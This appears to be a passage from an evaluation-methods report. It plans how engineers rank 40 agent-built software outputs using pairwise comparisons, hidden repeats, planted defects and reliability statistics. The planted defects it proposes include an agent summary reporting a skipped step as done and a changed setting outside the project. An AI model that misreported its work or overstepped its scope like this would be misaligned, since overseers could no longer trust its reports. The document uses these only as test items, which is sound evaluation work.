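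Having a judge rescore unchanged reports is a useful control when testing whether it notices missing material. In *RubricAtlas*, two AI judges gave lower scores on 20 and 22 of the 27 affected questions after relevant material was deleted from reports. But one judge's scores also fell by 2.5 points on average when it reassessed unchanged reports, so the deletions may not have caused all of those drops.

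People probably find a planted-defect pair easier to judge than an ordinary pair, because seeing two nearly identical outputs prompts them to look for a difference. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), which tested people on altered answers, notes that real errors are likely to be much harder to spot, so the detection rate for planted errors is best treated as an upper limit. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors in assertive responses. A planted error should therefore be worded as confidently as the text around it.

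### A plan for 40 agentic outputs

Suppose a developer wants to rank 40 finished versions of the same software project, all built by AI agents, and hires ten engineers who know that kind of software. The table gives a plan and the basis for each choice.

| Choice | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Random, with each output appearing equally often and sides assigned at random | Evidence: adaptive pairing inflated reliability in essay exercises |
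| Comparisons per piece | 20, or 400 comparisons in total | Evidence from shorter work; inference for agentic outputs |
| Time | 40 minutes per pair, nine pairs a day | Inference |
| Evidence shown | Test results, changes to the system, and an indexed log, without AI verdicts | Evidence from fact-checking and AI judges of code; inference for this use |
| Reading guide | Five questions, then an overall choice with no ties | Inference |
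| Second opinions | 40 of the 400 comparisons repeat a pair with a different judge | Inference |
| Hidden repeats | 40 extra, four per judge, on a later day with sides swapped | Established method; inference for the number |
| Planted defects | 25 defects, each shown to four judges, or 100 extra comparisons | Established method for AI judges; inference for people and for the number |

The total is 540 comparisons, or 54 for each of the ten engineers acting as judges. At 40 minutes each, the comparisons take 360 hours, or six days' work per engineer. The repeats and planted defects take about a quarter of that time. If the budget can't cover everything, ranking fewer outputs is probably better than dropping the planted defects, because nothing else in the plan measures whether judges notice serious errors.

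Each judge sees each of the 40 outputs about twice in the main ranking, so no one person's taste dominates any score. The planted defects should go into 25 spare outputs, since judges might recognise an altered copy of one they had already ranked. Suitable defects include a broken feature that the tests don't cover, a skipped step that the summary reports as done, and a changed setting outside the project. Another engineer should confirm that each defect is serious and that judges could find it from the evidence they see.

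Having four judges assess each defect makes shared errors visible. If each judge independently chose the defective version 20% of the time, there would be only about a 4% chance that all four chose it for at least one of the 25 defects. Two or three such defects would be strong evidence that the judges share a blind spot, and the type of defect would suggest what to add to the reading guide.

By the earlier formula, 20 comparisons per output should give a reliability of about .8 if the outputs have a spread of 1 logit, but only about .5 if the spread is 0.5 logits. In the second case, the developer should report a leading group instead of exact ranks.

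AI judges can compare all 780 possible pairs in both orders and also take the planted-defect test. Their choices should stay out of the human ranking because they would outnumber the engineers' choices, and any error the AI judges share would dominate the ranking. This recommendation is also an inference. A developer whose AI judges caught far more planted defects than the engineers did would have good reason to give the AI judges a larger role.

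The developer should publish each output's score and standard error, SSR, and split-halves reliability before and after correction. It should also publish the agreement rate from the second opinions and the repeat rate, each with its margin of error, which is roughly 12 to 14 percentage points at these sample sizes. Readers also need each judge's median time and how often judges chose the left-hand output.

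The developer should report how often judges chose the sound version over the one with a planted defect, for each type of defect, and how many defects fooled all four judges. If judges chose the sound version 80% of the time, the margin of error is 8 to 16 points, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If they chose it only 55% of the time, they noticed about one defect in ten, and the developer should present the ranking as one of apparent quality even if SSR is .9.
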